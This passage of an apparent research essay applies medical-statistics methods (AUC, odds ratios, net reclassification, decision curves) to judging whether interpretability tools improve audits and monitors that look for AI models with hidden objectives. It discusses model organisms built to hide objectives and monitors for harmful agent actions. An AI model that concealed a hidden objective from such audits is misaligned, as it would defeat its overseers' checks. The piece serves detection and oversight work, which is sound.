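Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a change in AUC. For a yes-or-no marker, it is the odds of a positive result among flawed cases divided by the odds among sound ones:

odds ratio = TPR/(1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)/FPR

Epidemiologists consider an odds ratio of 3 large. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) shows that, at a false positive rate of 10%, a marker with this odds ratio detects only 25% of cases. To detect 80% of cases, it must wrongly flag almost 60% of healthy people. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives the corresponding false positive rates for odds ratios of 1.5, 10 and 50. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

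| Odds ratio | FPR when TPR is 80% | TPR when FPR is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 57% | 25% |
| 10 | 29% | 53% |
| 50 | 7% | 85% |

Adjusting the odds ratio for the baseline doesn't solve the problem. Pepe, Janes and their co-authors looked at two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, treating CA-19-9 as established and CA-125 as new. After adjustment for CA-19-9, CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 and a p-value of 0.002. But at an FPR of 5%, adding CA-125 to CA-19-9 raised the share of cancers detected from 68% to 71%. A feature that an interpretability study finds "significantly associated" with deception after controlling for behaviour might improve detection just as little.

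### Testing whether there is any gain

Adding an input to a formula nearly always improves its fit to the data used to build it, even if the input is noise. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, therefore calls for validating every measure of improvement. Chen and colleagues illustrated the bias in a simulation with 15 markers. The AUC on the training data was too high on average, while the AUC on new cases was lower than an ideally trained formula would achieve. Both gaps shrank as the training set grew.

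White-box tools are especially prone to this problem. A probe may take thousands of activations as inputs, so if it is trained on only a few dozen models, it can separate the flawed ones from the sound ones by coincidence. The probe should also be trained on different models from those used to fit the combined formula. Otherwise, its scores look more accurate than they are, and the regression gives them too much weight.

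After the regression, researchers often run a second test of whether the rise in AUC is statistically significant. They usually use the DeLong test, which compares two AUCs measured on the same cases. This test fails badly when the models are nested (one contains all the inputs of the other) and are evaluated on the same data used to fit them.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated datasets of 500 patients. When the new marker was worthless, a test at the 5% level should have detected a gain in about 5% of datasets, but the DeLong test did so in fewer than 0.6%. It also missed real gains, detecting the new marker's contribution in 36% of datasets in one setting where the ordinary regression test detected it in about 90%. Chen and colleagues note that Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino reported similar findings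 in 2012 and also called this use of the test a mistake.

The DeLong test fails here because it assumes that the measured difference varies around the true one in a bell curve. With a worthless marker, the larger formula gives almost the same scores as the smaller one, and its AUC on the fitting data is seldom much below the baseline's. *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2017) shows that for formulas fitted to maximise the AUC, the correct distribution is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which can never be negative.

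The second test is also redundant. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that "the AUC does not rise" and "the marker does not change anyone's true probability" are the same hypothesis. Ranking cases by their true probability, given both scores, achieves the best possible TPR at every FPR. The combined ranking's TPR is therefore never below the baseline's, so the two areas can be equal only if the TPRs match at every FPR. The proof then shows that the probabilities with and without the marker must also be equal. This matches the worked example, where the best weight c on the tool's score is exactly zero when r is 0.5 and the tool adds nothing to the 0.92 baseline.

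Pepe, Kerr and their co-authors recommend testing the coefficient once and then estimating the size of the gain. In their example, 284 patients were suspected of having a narrowed kidney artery, which doctors could confirm only with a risky procedure. Adding a blood measurement to age, body mass and a physical sign raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval for the rise of 0.01 to 0.08. With the cut-off set to send 80% of true cases for the procedure, the share of patients without the condition who would undergo it fell from 44% to 31%. The researchers suggest that anyone who still wants to test performance should test whether the gain exceeds a minimum worthwhile size.

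Heller and colleagues argue that this minimum gain should be larger for an expensive or invasive marker than for a cheap and harmless one. By the same reasoning, it should be larger for access to a frontier model's weights, which takes staff time and creates a security risk. Their own example is a cheap marker, recent weight loss, in 206 patients with growths in the pancreas. Weight loss was clearly associated with high-risk growths (p = 0.006), but adding it raised the AUC only from 0.794 to 0.813.

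Chen and colleagues, then at the US Food and Drug Administration, argue that one test is not enough. They point out that the DeLong test works well for its intended purpose, comparing two fixed formulas on new cases. In their simulations of that situation, its false positive rate was close to the intended 5%. The regression test checks whether a marker would help given unlimited training data, whereas the comparison on new cases checks whether one fixed formula outperforms another.

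The comparison on new cases seems more useful for audits, because a developer or auditor will rely on a specific probe and method of combining its score with other evidence, both built from limited data. The comparison also works when a language model combines the evidence and there is no coefficient to test.

Testing on held-out cases requires more cases, and flawed models are expensive to make. Chen and colleagues simulated a new marker that raised the ideal AUC from 0.84 to 0.86. They used all the data for both fitting and testing. With 30 positive and 60 negative cases, an exact test detected the gain only 52% of the time. Detection rose to 85% when they doubled both numbers, and to 99% with 120 positive and 240 negative cases. Holding cases back would probably increase the number needed. So if a study with 20 model organisms finds no significant rise, the tool may still add something.

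### Repeated runs and related models

All these tests assume that the cases are independent. Ten-fold cross-validation violates this assumption. A researcher divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The ten results are not independent, because any two training sets share most of their data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 204 of 210 studies in leading journals that tested differences between such results treated them as independent.

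To see how much harm this does, Zeng and colleagues built pairs of predictors with equal expected performance by scrambling the same share of labels separately in two copies of a dataset. The most common tests should have found a difference 5% of the time, but they found one about 19% of the time, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. On the dataset where they tried the DeLong test, its rates were 21% and 77%. Pooling results from cross-validation therefore makes the DeLong test produce false positives, even though it misses real gains when models are refitted on the same data.

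Auditing games have their own versions of this problem. If an investigator agent audits each of 10 models 20 times, the evaluator has 200 results but still only 10 models. Runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together because some flaws are easier to find than others. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

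Here n is the total number of results, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 results carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. More runs would make the performance estimates for these 10 models more precise, but would add little information about other models.

An evaluator can avoid most of the error by treating the model as the unit of analysis. For success rates, the evaluator can average the runs on each model with and without the tool, take the difference, and calculate the uncertainty from how those differences vary between models. For the AUC, the evaluator can resample models, each with all its runs, and recalculate the rise each time. Pairing the results by model also removes much of the variation that comes from some flaws being harder to find than others.

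Models can be related too. Ten model organisms trained from one base model with the same recipe may share an accidental trace of that recipe in their activations, and a probe that detects the trace will succeed on all ten. If there are several such families, the evaluator should keep each one entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and resample families instead of single models. With only one family, the evaluator can't calculate how much the result would vary in another. The 720 models in *Pando*, for example, all came from Gemma-2-2B, so the paper's narrow confidence intervals apply only to models derived from that one.

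### Performance at low false positive rates

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under it. At least half of that area lies at false positive rates above 50%, which are too high for auditing or monitoring. Even at an FPR of 10%, a monitor that checked a million harmless actions a day would raise 100,000 false alarms.

Evaluators can instead fix the FPR at a tolerable level and report the TPR there. In the worked example, adding an independent tool to the 0.92 baseline raises the AUC by only 0.02, but it raises the TPR from 37% to 46% at an FPR of 1%, and from 76% to 83% at an FPR of 10%. A small rise in AUC can therefore come with a useful gain at the cut-off evaluators would use. A rise in AUC can also come with no useful gain, because real scores don't always follow normal curves and a tool may improve the ranking of cases only at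 false positive rates too high to use.

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, so it covers a range of cut-offs rather than one or all of them. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the range. For FPRs up to 10%, the independent tool in the example raises this average from roughly 60% to 68%. Pepe, Janes and their co-authors think comparing tests over a limited range of FPRs is probably more appropriate than using the full AUC for screening tests, which are given to large numbers of healthy people. Monitoring resembles screening in this respect.

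Both measures use less of the data than the full AUC, so they are less certain. With 180 sound models, an FPR of 1% corresponds to fewer than two of them, so one unusual model can move the cut-off a long way. A monitor's developers can measure an FPR of 0.1% reasonably well because they can collect many thousands of harmless actions, but a few hundred model organisms are too few for that. The evaluator should also choose the cut-off on separate data, because otherwise the FPR on new cases may be higher than the reported one.

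### Is the AUC too insensitive?

Many medical researchers have complained that the AUC hardly rises when they add markers they know to be important. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, used data on 26,901 women followed for about ten years. Age, blood pressure and smoking together predicted cardiovascular disease with an AUC of 0.76. Each of three cholesterol measures was strongly associated with the disease, but adding any one of them raised the AUC only to 0.77, so anyone who required a clear rise would have left cholesterol out.

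Cook explains that this happens because the AUC depends only on the order of cases. Moving one patient's risk above another's counts equally whether the risks are 1.0% and 1.1% or 5% and 20%. If a marker triples risk, the AUC doesn't distinguish between moving a patient from 1% to 3%, which wouldn't affect treatment, and moving one from 8% to 24%, which would change treatment under the guidelines of the time.

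Cook also points out that a perfectly calibrated prediction of future disease cannot reach an AUC of 1, because chance decides part of the outcome. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the maximum AUC is 0.83. This argument is weaker for pre-release audits, because the model already has or lacks a hidden objective when the auditor tests it, so a perfect test could in principle reach 1. The argument applies better to a monitor that predicts whether an agent will do something harmful later.

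Vickers and colleagues found that the DeLong test misses real gains when it is used on refitted models, and Pepe, Kerr and their co-authors found the same. The latter group suggest that this may help explain why people consider the AUC insensitive, and that the measure itself may be sound. A significant coefficient doesn't contradict a non-significant rise in AUC if the rise was tested this way, because the test was invalid.

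A small rise in AUC often correctly reflects a small improvement. CA-125 detected only 3 more cancers in every 100 at a fixed FPR, and no choice of test would make that a large improvement. A marker can matter greatly to a few patients and still do little for the accuracy of a screening programme. To find out whether the benefit to those few patients justifies the cost, an evaluator has to look at which decisions change, and the AUC does not measure that.

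A small rise can also reflect overlap among the inputs. When Cook removed any single factor except age from the full formula, the AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77 or 0.76, but that doesn't mean all the factors could be removed together. An evaluator testing several white-box tools should therefore add them as a set as well as one at a time, because two tools that duplicate each other will each appear to add nothing when the other is already present.

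Statisticians dissatisfied with the AUC proposed the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which counts cases that move to a higher or lower risk. It often gives a more impressive figure. Wong and Tse review a study of heart patients in which adding the protein troponin I to the usual risk factors raised the AUC by 0.03 and produced an NRI of 25%.

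## Why did net reclassification mislead?

The NRI adds up changes in two groups, patients who had the outcome and patients who didn't, so its maximum is 2, or 200%. An NRI of 25% therefore doesn't mean that troponin I improved the prediction for a quarter of the patients. *Net reclassification improvement* (2014), a review of 67 articles in leading medical journals, found that researchers commonly misinterpreted the index and sometimes calculated it incorrectly.

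In 2008, Michael Pencina and colleagues responded to the complaints about the AUC by proposing the NRI and a related measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). The NRI is based on risk categories, which doctors use to choose treatments. One guideline on coronary heart disease grouped patients by ten-year risk as below 6%, 6% to 20%, or above 20%. A marker that moves a patient into a higher category may change the treatment even if it hardly changes the AUC. Pencina and colleagues' example was HDL cholesterol, and *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* cites it as evidence that reclassification may be more sensitive than the AUC. The idea spread quickly. *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification* (2011) mentions 51 papers that used it within three years.

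### How the measures work

In an audit, the categories could be a low, medium or high probability of a hidden objective. Let "up" mean that adding a tool moves a model to a higher category, and "down" that it moves the model to a lower one. Then

NRI = [P(up | flawed) − P(down | flawed)] + [P(down | sound) − P(up | sound)]

The first bracket is the net share of flawed models that move up, and the second is the net share of sound models that move down. The category-free NRI, which Pencina and colleagues added in 2011, uses the same formula but counts any change in predicted probability, however small.

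The IDI takes the size of the changes into account. It compares the gap between the average predicted probabilities of flawed and sound models:

IDI = (flawed average − sound average, with the tool) − (flawed average − sound average, without it)

If the average predicted risk is 40% for cases with the outcome and 10% for cases without it, and adding the tool changes these to 45% and 9%, the gap grows from 30 to 36 percentage points and the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) is 0.06. The IDI also equals the two-category net reclassification improvement (NRI) averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 100%.

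### Adding shares of unequal groups

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden objective. They first use behavioural testing alone and then add access to internals.

| | Hidden objective (100 models) | Sound (900 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged after behavioural testing | 60 | 90 |
| Flagged with internals added | 70 | 135 |
| Change | +10 | +45 |
| Change as a share of the group | +0.10 | +0.05 |

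The auditors gain 10 detections but also 45 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct falls from 40% to 34%, and the number of wrong verdicts rises from 130 to 165. Yet with only two categories, flagged and not flagged, the NRI is 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, which suggests an improvement.

The NRI is positive because the two shares have different denominators. Each flawed model counts for one hundredth and each sound model for one nine-hundredth, so one extra detection offsets nine extra false alarms. This nine-to-one ratio is the ratio of sound to flawed models in the collection and does not depend on the harm each error does. If the collection had 500 models of each kind, the same rates would still give an NRI of +0.05, but with 50 more detections and only 25 more false alarms. With 10 flawed models in 1,000, the same rates would give one more detection and about 50 more false alarms.

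The auditors might not have needed internals to get this result. If the behavioural scores follow normal curves with the same spread in both groups, lowering the cut-off until it flags 135 sound models would catch 69 of the 100 flawed ones. The NRI would be +0.04 without any new information.

Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, found a similar pattern in data on 5,878 people, 209 of whom developed coronary heart disease during the study. They added a measurement of calcium in the heart's arteries to the usual risk factors, and classed anyone with a five-year risk above 10% as high-risk. Adding calcium moved a net 19.1% of the people who developed the disease into the high-risk category (about 40 people), but also a net 2.7% of those who didn't (about 150 people). The NRI was 0.164, but weighting the two groups by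 their size changes it to −0.020.

The same marker in the same people also gives very different results depending on the categories:

| Version of the NRI | Developed the disease | Did not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, divided at 10% risk | +0.191 | −0.027 | 0.16 |
| Three categories, divided at 3% and 10% | +0.225 | +0.023 | 0.25 |
| Category-free | +0.378 | +0.319 | 0.70 |

The three-category version counts a move from low to high risk the same as a move from low to medium. Among people without the disease, calcium moved many out of the middle category, some to low risk and some to high, which the positive figure for this group doesn't show. The category-free version gives the largest figure of the three, partly because it counts trivial changes. More than half of the people who stayed free of the disease had a new risk within 1% of the old one.

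The category-free NRI is also a poor measure of how much a marker adds to a particular baseline. Kerr and colleagues describe a marker whose category-free NRI is 0.622 whether the existing prediction has an AUC of 0.5 or 0.99, although the second leaves almost no room for improvement. For an independent, normally distributed tool with separation d, the value is 4Φ(d/2) − 2, which doesn't depend on the baseline. In the earlier worked example, an independent tool with an AUC of 0.76 therefore has a category-free NRI of 0.77 over either baseline, even though it raises one AUC by 0.08 and the other by only 0.02.

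### Useless markers with positive results

More seriously, the NRI can be positive for a marker that contains no information. Testing on new data normally protects against this kind of error, but not here.

*Net Reclassification Index* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2013) simulated 10,000 people with a baseline risk score and four markers that were useless by design. One formula with the markers and one without were fitted to 419 people, then compared on the other 9,581. The markers only added noise, and the AUC correctly fell by 0.012. But the category-free NRI was +0.129 and the two-category NRI was +0.023, both with p-values below 0.001. In 100 repeats with different random splits, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of the test sets, the two-category NRI in 82%, and the change in AUC in none.

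Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, ran a similar simulation with test sets of 420 or 840 people. The NRI gave false positives 18.8% to 34.4% of the time, while the ordinary likelihood-ratio test of the markers' coefficients did so about 5% of the time, as expected. The NRI's rates were lower than in the other simulation, probably because the test sets were smaller. If a useless marker's expected NRI is above zero, collecting more test data makes a false positive more likely. Janes and her co-authors called for scientific papers to stop using NRI p-values.

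### The role of poor calibration

notstatschat's *Net Reclassification Index* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, explains the problem with a deliberately silly example, which is easy to apply to the 1,000 models. After behavioural testing, a calibrated auditor would give each of the 150 flagged models a 40% probability of having a hidden objective, because 60 of them do. Each of the other 850 would get 4.7%. A second auditor has exactly the same evidence but exaggerates, giving 60% and 1%.

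| | Calibrated auditor | Exaggerating auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for flagged models | 40% | 60% |
| Probability for other models | 4.7% | 1% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.074 | 0.081 |

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for a flawed model, 0 for a sound one), correctly gets worse. The AUC stays the same because the order of the models hasn't changed. But the exaggeration raises the probability for 60 of the 100 flawed models and lowers it for 40, a net +0.20. It lowers the probability for 810 of the 900 sound models and raises it for 90, a net +0.80. The category-free NRI is the sum of the two, +1.00, which is half the maximum, and the IDI is +0.12, even though the second auditor has learnt nothing and made the probabilities worse.

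Researchers can produce a milder version of this by accident when they fit a formula to a small dataset:

1. The regression gives useless markers some weight by chance. In the training set that Pepe, Janes and colleagues describe, one useless marker got a coefficient of −0.57, not far in size from the 0.81 of a marker that really was predictive.
2. On new cases, this weight pushes the log-odds up or down at random. Near zero, an upward push changes the probability more than an equal downward push does.
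3. The regression keeps the average probability about right at each level of baseline risk, so among low-risk cases a few large rises balance many small falls. Of ten models at 2%, for example, two might rise to 6% and eight fall to 1%.
4. Among high-risk cases the pattern reverses. Of ten models at 98%, eight might rise to 99% and two fall to 94%.
5. Flawed models tend to have higher baseline risks than sound ones, so a larger share of them move up. The NRI counts only the direction of each move, so it comes out positive.

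Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) put slightly more emphasis on miscalibration than the blog post does, but the two explanations have similar practical implications. In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, they prove for one miscalibrated formula that adding an uninformative marker gives a positive NRI. They also point out that miscalibration cannot produce large gains in the Brier score or in measures derived from the ROC curve.

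Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, showed that the IDI has the same weakness. In their simulation, they produced an apparent improvement on the formula that had generated the data without adding any information, even though no model can predict better than that formula. They also compared a "greedy" decision tree, which was prone to overfitting, with a "modest" one. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017), the greedy tree had the better NRI on new data but the worse Brier score. A researcher could therefore raise the NRI by making predictions more extreme.

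### The defence and what survives

Supporters of the NRI reasonably reply that it requires calibrated models. Leening, Steyerberg, Pencina and colleagues argue this in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014). Cook reports their suggestion that researchers testing a marker in a new population may need to recalibrate both formulas before comparing them. Recalibration would rule out the exaggerating auditor.

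But calibration doesn't solve the problem of the unequal groups. The verdicts in the 1,000-model table could come from perfectly calibrated probabilities, and one detection would still count as much as nine false alarms in the sum. Recalibrating for a new population is also harder in audits than in medicine, because nobody knows how common hidden objectives are among released models.

Cook defends a more limited use of the NRI. Researchers should always report its two components separately, so that readers can see what happened to each group and reweight the components. They should also choose the categories in advance and, ideally, tie them to decisions such as whether to prescribe a statin. Cook is much less supportive of the category-free version, which behaves more like a measure of association than of improvement.

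Even with sensible categories, the NRI can mislead when evaluators compute it only on cases the baseline left uncertain. Cook warns that random changes in this intermediate group can produce a large and statistically significant NRI. Audits are exposed to this problem because auditors naturally save an expensive white-box tool for models on which behavioural testing was inconclusive. They can still use the tool that way, but evaluators need data from the full range of behavioural scores to correct the bias.

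Kerr and colleagues go further than Cook, and their case is convincing. With two risk categories, the components of the NRI are the rise in the true positive rate and the fall in the false positive rate, so they see no need to rename them. With three or more, they find it most informative to report how many people with and without the disease are placed in each category. An audit could do the same, with releasing, delaying and retraining a model as the categories.

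Researchers still use these measures despite the criticisms. In *Galectin-9, FABP4 and pentraxin-3 are associated with myocardial dysfunction*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 219 women receiving chemotherapy for breast cancer, 66 of whom developed heart problems. Adding three blood proteins to a clinical formula raised the AUC from 0.642 to 0.872. The researchers also report an IDI of 0.184 and a category-free NRI of 0.57, without separating women who developed heart problems from those who didn't. The rise in AUC is large, so the proteins may well be useful, although the researchers say the panel needs validation in other patients. The NRI adds little evidence of this, because readers can't tell which group's predictions improved or whether the changes would have affected treatment.

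### Changed verdicts in AI audits

Evaluators can make the same mistake in an AI audit without calculating an NRI. They might report that access to internals led auditors to change their verdicts on 55 of 1,000 models, as if every change were an improvement. In the table above, 55 is the smallest number of changes that fits the totals, and only 10 of them would be corrections. A report that described only those 10 models would be just as misleading. Evaluators could easily write such a report, because a hidden objective that an auditor found through activations makes a much better case study than a false alarm.

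Changes in confidence need the same caution. An investigator agent might give most flawed models a higher probability of having a hidden objective once it can see SAE features. The features may have helped, or the agent's probabilities may have become more extreme because it had more material to cite. Evaluators can test this by giving the agent features from an unrelated model. If its probabilities for flawed models rise just as often, the information in the tested model's activations isn't responsible.

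For each group, evaluators should report how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If the two error rates carry over, readers who think hidden objectives are much rarer in released models than in the test collection can use these counts to work out how many detections and false alarms to expect, which they couldn't do from the sum alone.

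## When does a better score lead to a better decision?

In the table of 1,000 models, adding internals to behavioural testing found 10 more hidden objectives but raised 45 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a hidden objective than to investigate a sound model. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that includes this judgement, which the counts and the AUC leave out. It needs only one number beyond the test results.

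### From a threshold to a net benefit

Suppose that flagging a model means delaying its release while a team investigates it. Let B be the benefit of investigating a model that has a hidden objective, and C the cost of investigating a sound one, both compared with releasing the model straight away. If the probability of a hidden objective is p, the expected gain from investigating is

p·B − (1 − p)·C

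The threshold probability, pt, is the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between investigating and releasing. The expected gain is zero at that point, so

C/B = pt/(1 − pt)

At a threshold of 10% this ratio is 1/9, so missing a hidden objective is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) obtain the ratio by asking for the maximum number of men a doctor would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, and so has a threshold of 10%. A developer could ask how many releases it would delay, at most, to catch one hidden objective.

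If investigating a flawed model counts as 1, each false alarm counts as −pt/(1 − pt). Adding these up over N models and dividing by N gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here TP is the number of flawed models that the auditors flag and FP the number of sound ones. A net benefit of 0.05 is as good as finding 5 hidden objectives in every 100 models without any false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the two flagging rules in the table give

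Behavioural testing: 0.060 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.050

With internals added: 0.070 − 0.135 × 1/9 = 0.055

Adding internals therefore slightly improves decisions at this threshold, before accounting for the cost of access. The table's NRI of +0.05 equals this gain divided by the prevalence only because the threshold and the prevalence are both 10%.

### Drawing a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. If a test gives each model a probability, the evaluator picks a threshold, flags every model at or above it, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this over a range of thresholds. For a test that only answers yes or no, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) sets the probability to 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The evaluator then flags the same models at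 every threshold, and only the weight of a false alarm changes. We can treat the two rules in the table as fixed yes-or-no tests.

"Investigate every model" and "investigate none" also belong on the graph, because a decision-maker could adopt either without running a test. A test with high accuracy can still do worse than one of them. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of 100 men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. Using a new marker, doctors would find 22 of the cancers and spare 25 healthy men a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the marker's net benefit is 0.164, compared with 0.167 for a biopsy of every man, so doctors would do better to biopsy them all.

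The next table gives four points on each curve for the 1,000 models. "Investigate none" always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Investigate every model | Behavioural testing | With internals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 25% | 3 | −0.200 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.800 | −0.030 | −0.065 |

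Below a threshold of about 4%, it is best to investigate every model. People with such a low threshold think a missed hidden objective is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, perhaps because the model will help run critical infrastructure. Even with access to the models' internals, the auditors clear 795 models, 30 of which (3.8%) have a hidden objective. That risk is too high for these people, so neither version of the audit is good enough for them to skip investigating the models it clears.

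Adding internals gives the best result for thresholds between about 4% and 18%. It produces 55 extra flags, of which 10 (18%) are correct, so the extra investigations are worthwhile for anyone whose threshold is below 18%.

Above 18%, the behavioural rule alone is better. A developer might fall in this range if it could easily withdraw a model after release, so that a miss was only two or three times as bad as a needless delay. Above 40%, it is best not to investigate at all, because only 40% of the models that behavioural testing flags have a hidden objective.

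Treating the two rules as fixed tests simplifies the arithmetic but can overstate the tool's value. If the behavioural scores follow the normal curves assumed earlier, an auditor with a 10% threshold should lower the cut-off until behavioural testing flags about 78 flawed and 199 sound models. The net benefit is then 0.056, slightly more than the fixed rule achieves with internals. An auditor with internals could also move the cut-off, so a fair comparison uses the best cut-off for each method at each threshold. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, by Chi and Birbil (2026), credits *Decision curve analysis revisited*, by Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), with showing that the best cut-off is where the slope of the ROC curve reaches a value set by the threshold and the prevalence.

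### The same tests where hidden objectives are rarer

Suppose that only 1% of models have a hidden objective, and that both rules keep their true and false positive rates. Adding internals then raises about 50 false alarms for each extra detection. Only 2% of the extra flags are correct, so the threshold above which behavioural testing alone is better falls from about 18% to 2%. In general,

break-even odds = (rise in TPR ÷ rise in FPR) × prevalence/(1 − prevalence)

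In this example the TPR rises by 10 percentage points and the FPR by 5, so the break-even odds are always twice the odds of a hidden objective in the population. The next table shows the thresholds at which each strategy is best.

| Prevalence | Every model | Internals added | Behavioural testing alone | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 26% | 26–67% | 67–86% | Above 86% |
| 10% | Below 4% | 4–18% | 18–40% | Above 40% |
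| 1% | Below 0.4% | 0.4–2% | 2–6% | Above 6% |

A test suite in which half the models are flawed understates the harm from false alarms because it contains relatively few sound models. At a threshold of 10%, adding internals would raise the net benefit in such a suite by 0.047, more than nine times the gain at 10% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, it would lower the net benefit from −0.005 to about −0.010. Both rules would then be worse than investigating nothing, even with the same error rates as in the suite.

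Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the two rates separately and recalculating the curve for several plausible prevalences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe the related cost curve, which shows the expected loss from errors under different assumptions about prevalence and harm. They also mention standardised net benefit, which is net benefit divided by prevalence, so its maximum is always 1. Standardising makes results from different populations easier to compare, but it doesn't change whether a test is useful or harmful.

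It is difficult to act on any test for a very rare flaw. Cook points out that for a condition affecting one person in 2,000, setting the threshold at the prevalence implies that a missed case is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Cook adds that predictions would have to be very precise to distinguish between such low risks. The same difficulty applies to a monitor that looks for rare harmful actions.

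### Counting the cost of the tool

A gain of 0.005 in net benefit means auditors must examine 1/0.005 = 200 models with the tool for each extra net detection. In every 1,000 models, they find 10 more hidden objectives but also get 45 more false alarms, which cancel out 5 of those detections at a threshold of 10%. If access, staff and computation together cost $20,000 per model, each extra net detection would cost $4 million. Whoever pays for the audit can compare that sum with the damage a hidden objective might do.

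The curve can also include the cost of the test. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg ask for the most cases a decision-maker would test to find one true case if the test were perfect. The reciprocal of that number is the "test harm", which they subtract from the net benefit at every threshold. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer would subtract 1/30, or about 0.033.

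In the audit example, a government willing to examine 500 models with a perfect tool would subtract 0.002 from the gain, which at a threshold of 10% falls from 0.005 to 0.003. The break-even threshold falls from 18% to 15%. If the government would examine only 100 models, it would subtract 0.010, and adding internals wouldn't be worthwhile at any threshold.

If the tool only ever adds flags, auditors can skip the 150 models that behavioural testing has already flagged. They would then need to use it on 170 models instead of 200 for each extra net detection.

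A tool can also be worth having when it finds nothing new. Suppose a probe flags the same 150 models as behavioural testing, so adding it changes no verdicts. If behavioural testing has a test harm of 0.010 and the probe only 0.001, replacing behavioural testing with the probe raises the net benefit at a threshold of 10% from 0.040 to 0.049. That is a bigger gain than adding internals produced. But there is no gain if the developer still runs the full behavioural tests, and the probe's test harm has to include training it and arranging access to activations.

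Such savings are likely to matter most in monitoring. In an audit before release, they might instead give staff time to run more behavioural tests. An evaluator should then measure what those extra tests find, because the benefit would come from them.

### Predictions that are too high or too low

When auditors act on probabilities, net benefit depends on calibration as well as ranking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk is told his risk is 4% and may decline a biopsy he needs.

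In the previous section, the calibrated auditor gave flagged models a 40% probability and the others 4.7%, while the exaggerating auditor gave them 60% and 1%. At a threshold of 10%, both auditors would investigate the same 150 models, so their net benefit is equal. At 3%, the calibrated auditor would investigate every model, for a net benefit of 0.072, while the exaggerating auditor would investigate only the 150, for a net benefit of 0.057. At 50%, the calibrated auditor would investigate none, while the exaggerating auditor would investigate the 150 and do net harm. Exaggeration can raise the NRI, but it never raises net benefit, and it lowers net benefit only where it leads to a worse decision.

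Evaluators have to check case by case how much miscalibration matters. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The women had 23% more cancers than it predicted, but at every threshold from 5% to 40% it still did better than giving advanced surgery to all of them or to none. But two models for prostate biopsy did no better than a biopsy of every man with a raised antigen level unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a risk that high before having a biopsy.

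Chi and Birbil cite a proof that if predictions match the observed frequencies at every level of predicted risk, using them cannot do worse than treating everyone or treating no one. But an auditor who calibrates probabilities on a suite where half the models have hidden objectives loses this guarantee in a population where hidden objectives are rare.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., final version 2025) recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome group. These would suit audits too, although a few dozen model organisms are too few for a reliable calibration plot. The 2024 version mentions early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group.

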